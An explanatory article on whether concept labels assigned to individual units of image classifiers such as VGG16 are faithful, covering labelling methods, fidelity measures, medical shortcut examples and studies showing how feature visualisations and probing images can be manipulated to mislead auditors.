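# Faithfulness of explanations that assign one concept to each unit of an image network

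## Units, concepts and three claims an explanation can make

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through layers of simple arithmetic. Training, not a programmer, sets the millions of numbers in those layers, so the finished network comes with no explanation of why it puts a given photograph in a given class. Many researchers try to explain the network by naming its internal parts one at a time, "crowd" for one, "grass" for another. Some then write the whole classifier as logical rules over the named parts. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still describes the filters of a convolutional network as natural detectors of local visual concepts, and presents a method that turns them into the conditions of rules. Such an explanation is easy to read, but it can be false about the network in several ways, and a test that catches one kind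 of falsehood may miss the others.

### From image to class

VGG16, a simple image network that Simonyan and Zisserman published in 2014, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 64 units, often called filters or kernels. Each unit has 27 weights (a three-by-three patch in three colours) and one constant. The unit slides across the image, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the results and the constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is a grid of numbers, one per position, called a feature map. For instance, a unit with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces large numbers along some vertical edges and small ones over plain sky.

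The second layer does the same to the first layer's 64 feature maps, so its units can combine edges into corners or textures, and later layers combine those. At five points a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block, which halves the height and width of the maps. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) lists the sizes layer by layer. The thirteenth and last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 feature map that pooling reduces to 7 by 7. Each of those 49 numbers corresponds to one square of a coarse grid over the image, although pixels well outside that square also affect the number.

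The 512 small maps together hold 25,088 numbers. Three dense layers follow, in which each neuron computes one weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The last dense layer has one neuron per class, and the softmax function turns these neurons' scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 3 for street, 1 for forest and 0 for desert become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

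A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a dense layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any part of a network that can have a meaning of its own, including weighted mixtures of channels. Explanations such as "crowd" and "grass" mostly describe single channels.

### What a label asserts

Naming a unit means matching two functions. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats a unit as a function from an image to an activation, which is the strength of the unit's response. It treats a concept as a function from an image to the probability, between 0 and 1, that the concept is present. A convolutional unit produces a feature map, which must first be reduced to one number, for example its average or maximum. Labelling a unit "crowd"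 then means claiming that its activation is high on the images where the crowd function is high, and low on the rest.

That statement describes what activates the unit but not how the unit affects later layers. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based explanations, which describe the inputs that activate a unit, from output-based explanations, which describe its effects, and evaluate only the former.

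### A road-scene rule and its three claims

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, trained VGG16 to distinguish photographs of desert roads, forest roads and streets. They reduced each unit of the last convolutional layer to true (active) or false (inactive), and used a decision-tree algorithm to extract a program of 25 rules from the results. They then named units in those rules by looking at the ten training images that activated each one most strongly. With the names in place, one rule reads:

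crowd and not grass → street

An explanation of an image network might be the rule "if the crowd unit is active and the grass unit is not, the class is street." Accepting this explanation means accepting three claims.

- The label claim is about the name. The unit called "crowd" is active when, and only when, the image contains a crowd.
- The agreement claim is about outputs. The rule program gives the same class as the network on every image.
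- The use claim is about mechanism. The network's output depends on the crowd unit in the way the rule describes, so that switching the unit on in an image where the grass unit is inactive would make the network output "street".

Townsend and colleagues have uneven evidence for the three claims. They measured how well the rules perform, but the label rests on a handful of images. The images they print for the crowd unit all come from the street class, so "busy street" would fit them as well as "crowd" does. The images for the grass unit are mostly deserts with patches of grass. They also make a claim about use when they write of the rule that "this is enough information for the CNN to identify the location", but they tested it by comparing outputs and never switched a unit off.

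Three invented classifiers show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Each classifier outputs "street" when its score is above zero and "not street" otherwise. The letters c, g, k and h stand for the crowd, grass, kerb and house-front units, each of which is either active (1) or inactive (0). The explanation is the same for all three classifiers: the output is "street" if c is active and g is not, and "not street" otherwise.

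| Invented classifier | Score for "street" | Label claim | Agreement claim | Use claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerbs | k − g − 0.5 | holds | holds | fails |
| Bollards | c − g − 0.5 | fails | holds | holds |
| House fronts | c + h − g − 0.5 | holds | fails | holds |

In the kerb classifier, the crowd unit does detect crowds, but nothing downstream depends on it. The rules still match the network on all the available photographs because kerbs and crowds always occur together in them. A picture of an empty street with a kerb would reveal the difference. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove the general point with a similar construction. Two input features always have equal values. The classifier's output depends on the sign of one and the explanation's output depends on the sign of the other, so the outputs always agree even though the classifier and the explanation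 use different features.

In the bollard classifier, the rule describes the mechanism exactly, but the unit's name is inaccurate. The unit responds to any cluster of upright shapes, whether people or bollards. The rule program takes the unit's activation as input, so it still matches the network perfectly. But a person who applies the rule by eye to a photograph of bollards will see no crowd and predict the wrong output.

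In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) produced a failure much like this in a real system. They studied models that insert a layer of named concept detectors between a trained network and a final classifier. Each detector is a learned combination of units rather than a single channel. On synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, where the true concepts are known, one set of detectors that had learned its concepts from visually different pictures was right about them 77% of the time. The final classifier trained on these detectors still reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced it with one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%, which shows that the trained classifier had relied on useful signals whose names were unreliable.

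The house-front classifier has a correctly named crowd unit, and switching that unit on in a scene without grass always makes the classifier output "street". The program is merely incomplete, because it omits house fronts, which can also produce "street" without any people. If 30 of 100 test images show empty, grassless streets lined with houses, and the program and the network agree on the other 70, the program disagrees with the network on 30% of the images.

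In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the label claim and the use claim separately, though in a language model rather than an image classifier. They took 300 neurons with highly rated explanations. Only half of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its explanation, and 64% of the texts that fitted the explanation activated the neuron. To test the use claim, they transplanted a neuron's value from one input to another and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations suggested.

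### Accuracy, fidelity, plausibility and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's output matches the true class. Fidelity compares an extracted model with the original network and leaves the truth out of it:

fidelity = 1 − (number of inputs on which the two outputs differ ÷ number of inputs)

Suppose a network and a rule program classify ten images. Both are right on six, both make the same mistake on two, and only the network is right on the remaining two. Their outputs differ on two images, so fidelity is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The network's accuracy is also 0.8, and the rules' accuracy is 0.6. An explanation of a network should reproduce its errors, so shared mistakes count towards fidelity. In an example from Townsend and colleagues, both the network and the rules classify a forest photograph, with people and no grass, as a street.

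Accuracy figures cannot replace a measurement of fidelity. On the test images, the network was right 94.7% of the time and the rules 90.3%. Fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 85.0%, if the two never erred on the same image, to 95.6%, if the rules repeated every one of the network's mistakes.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that even an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person relying on it cannot tell which one. Rudin also argues that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, since it would then be the original model. This is true if fidelity covers every conceivable input, but a different mechanism can match the model perfectly on a collected set of inputs, as the kerb classifier does.

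Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The road-scene rule is rather implausible, since nobody would conclude from people and an absence of grass that they were standing in a street, but it may accurately describe a network that has only ever had to separate streets from forests and deserts.

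Plausibility can also do harm. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and showed 41 law students either the classifier itself or one of three explanations of it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the classifier would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that had 98.2% fidelity but left out race and gender. Among those who saw an explanation with slightly higher fidelity that included race and gender, the figure was 10%. The groups had only about ten people each, but the gap is very wide, and the participants' reasons confirm that it came from which features the explanations named.

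Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and for a rule with named units it covers all three claims. Authors often use the word for just one of them, so a reported faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which claim it tested. Yan and colleagues mean that the concept captures the unit's function, which is the label claim. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether a simple model given only the explanation can reproduce the network's outputs, which is close to fidelity. Nobody can look up a network's decision process, so every measurement is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem.

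### When the label is wrong in a hospital

Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical case from medicine. A network predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, and an explanation attributes the prediction to a unit labelled "lung opacity", a whitish area where the lung should look dark. The unit actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. As with the bollard classifier, the network does use the unit and rules built on it can have perfect fidelity, but the label is false. The label is also highly plausible, because opacity is what a doctor would look for.

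The ingredients of the case are real. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from another, so the source of an image was itself strong evidence of disease. A network trained to identify the source was right on more than 99.9% of the images from those two systems, and heat maps showed that it had picked up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. A pneumonia network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from the third. (The score is the chance that an image with pneumonia ranks above one without; guessing gives 0.5.)

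These results do not establish that the pneumonia network used the token. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* tested this directly for COVID-19 classifiers by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and the change was larger than when random patches of the same size were swapped.

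A doctor who relies on the "lung opacity" label is most at risk of being misled at a new hospital. If a patient there has an opacity but the X-ray lacks the familiar marking, the unit stays inactive. The explanation then reads "no lung opacity", and the doctor may count it as a second opinion against what is visible on the film. Fidelity does not reveal the error, because the rules and the network depend on the same unit and go wrong together. Comparing the predictions with confirmed diagnoses will reveal a drop in accuracy, but not that the label is wrong. To find the fault, someone has to record the unit's activation on X-rays that show opacities without the marking and on X-rays that show the marking on healthy lungs.

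## Giving a unit a concept label

To label units, researchers choose a vocabulary of concepts, a probing dataset on which to record each unit's activations, a way to summarise each feature map, and a score for how well a concept matches the recorded activations. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label. Since 2014 researchers have changed all four choices, mostly to save manual work, and each change has altered which labels are possible and which errors are likely.

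### Naming units by eye

People assigned the early labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied two networks with the same architecture, one trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene and the other 1,000 kinds of object. They ran about 200,000 images through both and kept the ones that activated each unit most strongly. Because a photograph contains many things, they also located the part of each image that affected the unit's activation. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, recorded how much the activation changed, and repeated this about 5,000 times per image, moving the patch three pixels each time. For units after the last convolutional layer of the scene network, the part that affected activation averaged 72 pixels across, although the architecture allowed for 195.

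Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the 60 top images for each unit, cropped to those regions. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and put the name into one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. In each layer, around 60% of the units got a name that fitted more than 75% of their images. Units in early layers mostly had names like "blue" or "horizontal lines". Many units in late layers were named after objects, even in the scene network, which was trained without object labels.

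Townsend and colleagues named the units in their road-scene rules in much the same way, using ten images for each unit. The method is slow, and a person who labels a unit "crowd" has seen only images that activate it, so they would miss any images of crowds that don't activate it.

### Network Dissection: scoring overlap with segmented images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with an annotated dataset. The dataset, Broden, merges five existing collections and covers about 1,200 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most concepts are annotated with a mask that marks exactly which pixels show them, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. The procedure for one unit has six steps.

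1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's feature maps.
2. Set the threshold so that 0.5% of all the numbers in those feature maps lie above it.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotated image, and fill in the new positions by interpolating between the old ones.
4. Mark a pixel as active if the enlarged map reaches the threshold there.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that are active and also show the concept. Divide by the number of pixels that are active, show the concept, or both. This is the intersection over union (IoU), with both counts summed over the whole dataset.
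6. Take the concept with the highest IoU as the label, and call the unit a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

This invented example uses an image of only 16 squares. The numbers are a unit's enlarged feature map, the threshold is 2.5, and the annotators have marked the lower half of the image as grass.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
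| Row 2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Row 3 (grass) | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Row 4 (grass) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The unit is active in five squares, grass appears in eight, and three squares have both. The union is 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 squares, so the IoU on this image is 3/10 = 0.3. Suppose a second image has six squares of grass and the unit is never active in it. This image adds nothing to the intersection and six squares to the union, so the IoU for the two images together falls to 3/16, or about 0.19. Grass that the unit misses therefore lowers the label's IoU, which the 60 top images could never show.

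The cut-off of 0.04 is very lenient. If the active area and the concept's area are equally large, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. But even 0.04 is hard to reach for large concepts, because the fixed activation threshold leaves only 0.5% of all pixels active. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels and every active pixel falls inside it, the IoU is about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, and the unit does not count as a detector. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular label is right.

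They also had people check the labels. Raters saw 15 highlighted patches per unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which raters had accepted a name written by a person, which were 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these units, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures. Even in the last layer, raters confirmed the automatic labels for about 138 of the 256 units, just over half.

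A unit can also score well above the cut-off and still have a label that is too narrow. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image network, matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144, but it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Another matched "dog" with an IoU of 0.152, but it also responds to horses.

### Labels without masks

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, and adding concepts to the vocabulary requires drawing more of them. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids masks by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the two embeddings similar when the text fits the image.

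CLIP-Dissect first computes the similarity between every probing image and every word in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the mean of the unit's feature map on every image as its activation, and picks the word whose similarities best match these activations. The images need no annotation, and labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

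The matching score needs some care, because a word like "outdoors" fits the top images of a great many units. The remedy is a score called weighted pointwise mutual information:

score = log p(word | the unit's top images) − λ log p(word)

The first term rewards words that fit this unit's top images, and the second penalises words that fit the top images of units in general. λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "outdoors" has a probability of 0.6 for this unit and 0.5 for units in general, while "grass" has 0.3 and 0.02. With λ = 1, "grass" scores higher (2.71 against 0.18). With λ = 0.2, "outdoors" scores higher (−0.37 against −0.42). The unit's label therefore changes with λ, even though the network and the images stay the same.

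Oikarinen and Weng used the output layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct name is its class, to measure how much such choices matter. Their vocabulary was the 1,000 class names. SoftWPMI, the score they chose, is a version of the formula above that weights images by rank and uses only the top 100. The table shows the share of neurons that received exactly the right name.

| Matching score | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet validation images |
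|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| Rank reordering | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| Weighted mutual information | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

The network was trained on ImageNet, whereas CIFAR-100 consists of tiny pictures of other things. With the best score, changing only the probing dataset halved the number of correct labels. The 95% is also a best case, because training forces each output neuron to stand for one nameable class and the vocabulary contained every correct label. Neither condition holds for units inside the network. The researchers judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen internal units and found a good match for 65.5%.

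CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron correctly from images that don't show the concept. Using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, it found the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A person who checked that label against the top images would reject it, even though it is correct.

A single word describes some units poorly. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, give the example of a unit that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. Their method, MILAN, labels each unit with a phrase instead. It represents the unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. An image-captioning model proposes 50 descriptions of what the regions have in common, and MILAN selects one using the mutual-information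 formula with λ = 0.2. To train the models, the researchers showed people the top regions of about 20,000 units from seven networks and collected 60,000 descriptions.

MILAN's phrases agreed better with human descriptions than Network Dissection's words did. On a text-similarity measure with a maximum of 1, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 for one network, and 0.31 and 0.22 for the network with the smallest gap. Hernandez and colleagues present these modest scores as a sanity check, not as proof that the method is reliable. In the failures they show, MILAN called brass instruments "noodle dishes", gave vague phrases like "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings of the highlighted region. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) add in *CoSy* that MILAN needs a collection of human descriptions, which limits it on tasks outside that collection. An X-ray network would be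 an example.

### Searching an ontology

CLIP and captioning models are networks that nobody fully understands. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) wanted a labelling step that a person could follow, so in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* they used Concept Induction, a form of logical search. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and an ontology, which here is a hierarchy of classes built from statements such as "a dog is a kind of animal". The search returns a class, or a combination of classes, that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

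The researchers trained a network on ten kinds of scene and labelled the 64 neurons of a dense layer. For each neuron, the positives were the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negatives were those that produced at most 20%. Human annotators had already listed the objects in every image, and the researchers linked each object to the class of the same name in an ontology of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The resulting label was "cross walk" for one neuron and the combination "footboard, chain" for another.

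The vocabulary is smaller in practice than two million classes. Only a class that matches an annotated object, or sits above one in the hierarchy, can cover any image, so the method still depends on what the annotators wrote down. The matching score has a weakness too:

coverage = (positives that the class covers + negatives that it leaves out) ÷ (all positives and negatives)

With 10 positives and 490 negatives, a class that covers no image has a coverage of 490/500 = 0.98. Dalal and colleagues mention that their positive sets were smaller than their negative sets, so a coverage close to 1 is weaker evidence than it appears. Concept Induction did produce varied labels, with 69 distinct concepts for 64 neurons, while CLIP-Dissect gave the same neurons only 22 different labels.

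### Letting a language model propose the words

The most recent methods try to avoid relying on fixed vocabularies and on the images that activate a unit most. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and scores each by the unit's mean activation on 50 photographs of that class. Five of the best names and five random ones go onto a scoreboard. A language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on those pictures becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three leading concepts. The concept with the highest score on the board becomes the unit's label.

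For one unit, the board began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then produced "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly than either. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower than "weightlifting", although the researchers think it captures the unit's broader theme. The result illustrates that the score favours concepts whose pictures activate the unit strongly, even if they cover only some of what the unit responds to.

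The researchers tested 100 units in each of six networks. They generated images of each label and measured how often such an image activated the unit more strongly than a reference image did, where chance is 0.5. LINE averaged 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84, INVERT 0.82 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76, though a software bug lowered the last figure. For 25% of the units on average, the winning label came from the language model rather than the ImageNet names.

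This comparison favours LINE, because LINE picks labels by activation on images from the same generator that the test uses to score them. To address this, Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, and its scores fell but stayed above the others. They also correlated activations on real photographs with another model's estimate of how well the label fitted each photograph. LINE came first overall on this measure too, though Describe-and-Dissect beat it on both networks trained on scenes.

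They then used an image editor to erase the labelled object from photographs. The activations of the units labelled "volcano" and "steam train" dropped almost to zero when those objects were removed. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left traces of its own, and in those cases nobody could tell whether the label or the editing was at fault.

LINE has trouble with concepts that a generator cannot draw, and with units whose concept is far from every name on the starting board. It never found "graduation attire", for example, because the ImageNet names gave the language model no useful hint.

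### Comparing with similar images that leave the unit inactive

If spiders appear in nearly all the top images of a unit that responds to webs, every method that relies on those images will tend to answer "spider". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each top image with a lookalike: the image with the most similar CLIP embedding among those that activate the unit less than average. What the two have in common cannot explain why the unit responds to only one of them. The method therefore removes the shared part before it compares the image with any words. If p is the embedding of the top image and n that of its lookalike, both of length 1, the adjusted embedding is

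p − γ (p · n) n

where p · n is the similarity of the two and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove.

In a simplified version of the researchers' own example, with invented numbers, a unit responds to cartons, and cats often sit in them. The first number of an embedding stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". The top image is p = (0.6, 0.8), and the lookalike, which shows only a cat, is n = (0, 1). Before the adjustment, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6, so the label is "cat". The similarity p · n is 0.8, and with γ = 1 the adjusted embedding is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0). "Carton" now scores 0.6 and "cat" 0, so the label becomes "carton". The full method does this for 30 pairs, adds up the results with more weight on stronger activations, and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the sum.

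The experiments covered 200 units from each of two convolutional networks and features from sparse autoencoders, where each feature is a learned mixture of a network's units. In one test, the researchers generated images of each label and measured the unit's mean activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation on any probing image. For ResNet-50, the figure was 34.4% with Contrastive Semantic Projection, 31.1% with CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% with SemanticLens, which Contrastive Semantic Projection extends. Better candidate labels raised the figure about as much as the better score did. When a vision-language model saw both the top images and the lookalikes and added its own suggestions to the vocabulary, the three figures rose to 41.2%, 38.9% and 34.1%. Seeing the lookalikes also made the model's suggestions less repetitive, with 529 distinct labels out of 600, compared with 390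 when it saw only the top images.

Contrastive Semantic Projection labelled one autoencoder feature "spider web", and pictures of spider webs activated it strongly. Other methods labelled the same feature "spider" or "garden spider", although pictures of spiders barely activated it.

The subtraction can also remove too much. Another feature responds to elephants, and its lookalikes showed other animals in the same landscape. With γ = 1, the method removed most of the animal content and returned "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it returned "African elephant".

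In a network for skin-cancer images, top images and lookalikes had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction (γ = 1) leaves a remainder only 28% as long as the original embedding. When the vocabulary held only the eight diagnoses, the labels Contrastive Semantic Projection chose with γ = 1 had a correlation of 12.2% with the activations, compared with 21.5% for CLIP-Dissect's labels. With γ = 0.5 and suggestions based on lookalikes, Contrastive Semantic Projection reached 25.3% and CLIP-Dissect 22.9%. Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose γ in advance. This is an obstacle in medicine, where few people can recognize a wrong label by looking at it.

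The six automatic methods make these choices:

| Method | Vocabulary | Probing images | Activation summary | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | About 1,200 annotated concepts | Broden, with masks | Active pixels at the top 0.5% | IoU |
| CLIP-Dissect | Any word list | Any images | Mean of the feature map | SoftWPMI |
| MILAN | Free phrases | Held-out images of the network's own kind | 15 top images with active regions | Weighted mutual information |
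| Concept Induction | Wikipedia classes linked to annotated objects | Scenes with lists of objects | Above 80% or below 20% of the maximum | Coverage |
| LINE | Free phrases, starting from 1,000 class names | Generated for each candidate | One pooled number per image | Mean activation |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | Class names plus suggestions from a model | Any images | Top images and their lookalikes | Similarity after subtraction |

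### Why a label can be wrong

Some concept always scores highest, so a unit with no nameable concept still gets a label unless the method can leave units unlabelled. Network Dissection does this only when the top score falls below its lenient cut-off. The top score alone also doesn't show how close the other candidates were. Dalal and colleagues labelled one neuron "cross walk", but the third-ranked concept, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993. The maximum is 1, so "cross walk" led "bushes, bush" by at most 0.007. Researchers can publish the next few candidates and their scores beside each label with no extra work.

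When the vocabulary lacks the right word, the method returns a similar one. Oikarinen and Weng measured this on output neurons by scoring how close each label's meaning was to that of the true class name, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 English words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Longer lists help, but they also contain more wrong answers that resemble the right one. The label "elephant tree" was available only because the vocabulary came from the thousands of class names in the largest version of ImageNet.

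The top images are also a tiny, unusual sample. SoftWPMI uses 100 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 0.2%, and MILAN uses 15 images. A unit may respond most strongly to dense crowds, but also respond half as strongly to railings and bookshelves. Oikarinen and Weng warn that some units may do different things at different levels of activation, and that most methods, including their own, will miss this.

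The label that best describes a unit's strongest activations can fail to be the best description of its ordinary behaviour. The experiments on Contrastive Semantic Projection provide some evidence for this. They compared the method with Linear Explanations, a competitor that uses a unit's whole range of activations. Labels from Linear Explanations produced weaker activations on generated images than those from Contrastive Semantic Projection, but they correlated better with activations across all real images (27.6% against 24.2%).

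A rule such as "crowd and not grass → street" treats "crowd" as true when the unit's activation exceeds some threshold, which may be far below the activations of the images used to name the unit. The crowd condition would then hold for many images that nobody looked at when naming the unit. Sampling images from just above the threshold can show whether the label still fits.

### Pictures of a unit that have nothing to do with its behaviour

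Feature visualisation generates an image instead of using photographs. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, until a pattern such as feathers or wheels appears. People then name the unit after the pattern. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to the network can make the pattern depict anything while the network still classifies photographs as before.

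Their first trick is a small circuit. Take a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a new detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic pattern. With a large constant k, three further units compute

B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

On a photograph, the detector E outputs 1, so B is zero and the new unit A equals F, which means it responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E outputs 0, so C is zero and A equals D, and the resulting picture shows a doughnut. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, because patterns that grow out of noise look very different from photographs. When the researchers rewired the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, in this way, its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

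The researchers' other method does not use a detector. Synthetic patterns produce far larger activations than photographs do, so they added a component to each unit that stays at zero for every natural image and switches on only when the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. Visualizing any of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

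Few people have a motive to rig a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one, Inception-V1. If the picture for the "cat" output neuron explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the preceding layers as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations in every layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

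They also proved a limit that better pictures cannot remove. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a person knows exactly which images produce those two extremes. For any other image, the person can guess 0.5 and be wrong by at most 0.5. If the person knows only that the function is a neural network, no method of interpreting the two extreme images guarantees a smaller error. The person cannot even tell from them whether a new image's activation will be closer to 0 or 1. A better guarantee requires knowing much more about the function, for instance that it barely changes between similar images.

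The proof concerns the worst case, and feature visualisation may work better on real units. Still, Geirhos and colleagues sensibly advise using it to come up with ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, looking at real images as well, and running the layer-by-layer comparison on any new visualisation method. They advise outside auditors who did not train the network not to rely on feature visualisation at all. LINE's users could also run the layer-by-layer comparison, since its labels depend on generated pictures, although those look much more like photographs than feature visualisations do.

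### Small changes to the probing images

Labels based on real images are open to another kind of interference, which doesn't change the network. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, altered the probing images and then ran Network Dissection and MILAN as usual. Their main test network was a VGG16 trained to recognise scenes.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on pixel values between 0 and 1, changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. That much noise is about five of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Some of the new labels may be near-synonyms of the old ones, so for MILAN the researchers also measured how similar the phrases were before and after, with 1 for identical phrases. In the last convolutional layer, the average similarity was 0.89 with noise of 0.01 and 0.74 with noise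 of 0.05. In an early layer, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.84 over the same range. Labels are therefore less stable for the units for objects and scenes, which are the ones people most want to name.

Deliberate changes did far more damage. The attacker picks a unit, its current concept and a false one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the pixels, by amounts too small to see, so that the unit's activation falls where the image shows the current concept and rises where it shows the false one. Changing fewer than 10% of the probing images altered the labels of more than 80% of units. In one case both methods relabelled a unit for buses as a unit for beds. The attacker needs access to the network but need not know which matching score the labeller uses.

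Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who searches a network for units that respond to skin colour, using images supplied by the developer. A developer who wanted to mislead the auditor could alter those images without the auditor noticing. Anyone can repeat the random-noise experiment as a test of stability by adding faint noise to the probing images, labelling the units again, and distrusting the labels that change. This test does not protect against a developer who has tampered with the images beforehand. For that the auditor needs independent images, which the researchers doubt auditors can collect for every task.

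## Whether one unit carries one concept

If a unit has no single concept, no single-concept name for it can be right, even with clean probing images and a good matching score. The evidence on whether units carry single concepts is mixed. Units in trained networks match human concepts much more often than random mixtures of units do. But many units also respond strongly to unrelated things, and most concepts affect several units at once. Some researchers have responded by writing longer descriptions of each unit, and others by dividing or replacing the units. Most of these remedies improve the measured fit, but a longer description can fit better without being more accurate.

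### Rotating a layer

The scene network of Zhou and colleagues developed units that detect objects without being trained to, but such units could be less special than they look. If every direction in a layer's activation space matched a recognisable concept, any weighted mixture of units would also look like a detector, and earlier work had reported this for random mixtures. Bau and colleagues tested the idea by rotating a layer.

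A rotation replaces the outputs of a layer's units with an equal number of weighted sums of those outputs, without losing information. For instance, let c be the output of a crowd unit at one position in the image, and g the output of a grass unit. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new units:

A = 0.71c + 0.71g
B = 0.71g − 0.71c

For a crowd without grass (c = 1, g = 0), A is 0.71 and B is −0.71. For grass without a crowd, both are 0.71. Unit A is equally active for crowds and for grass, so neither concept alone describes it. A later layer can still recover the original outputs, because 0.71(A − B) = c and 0.71(A + B) = g.

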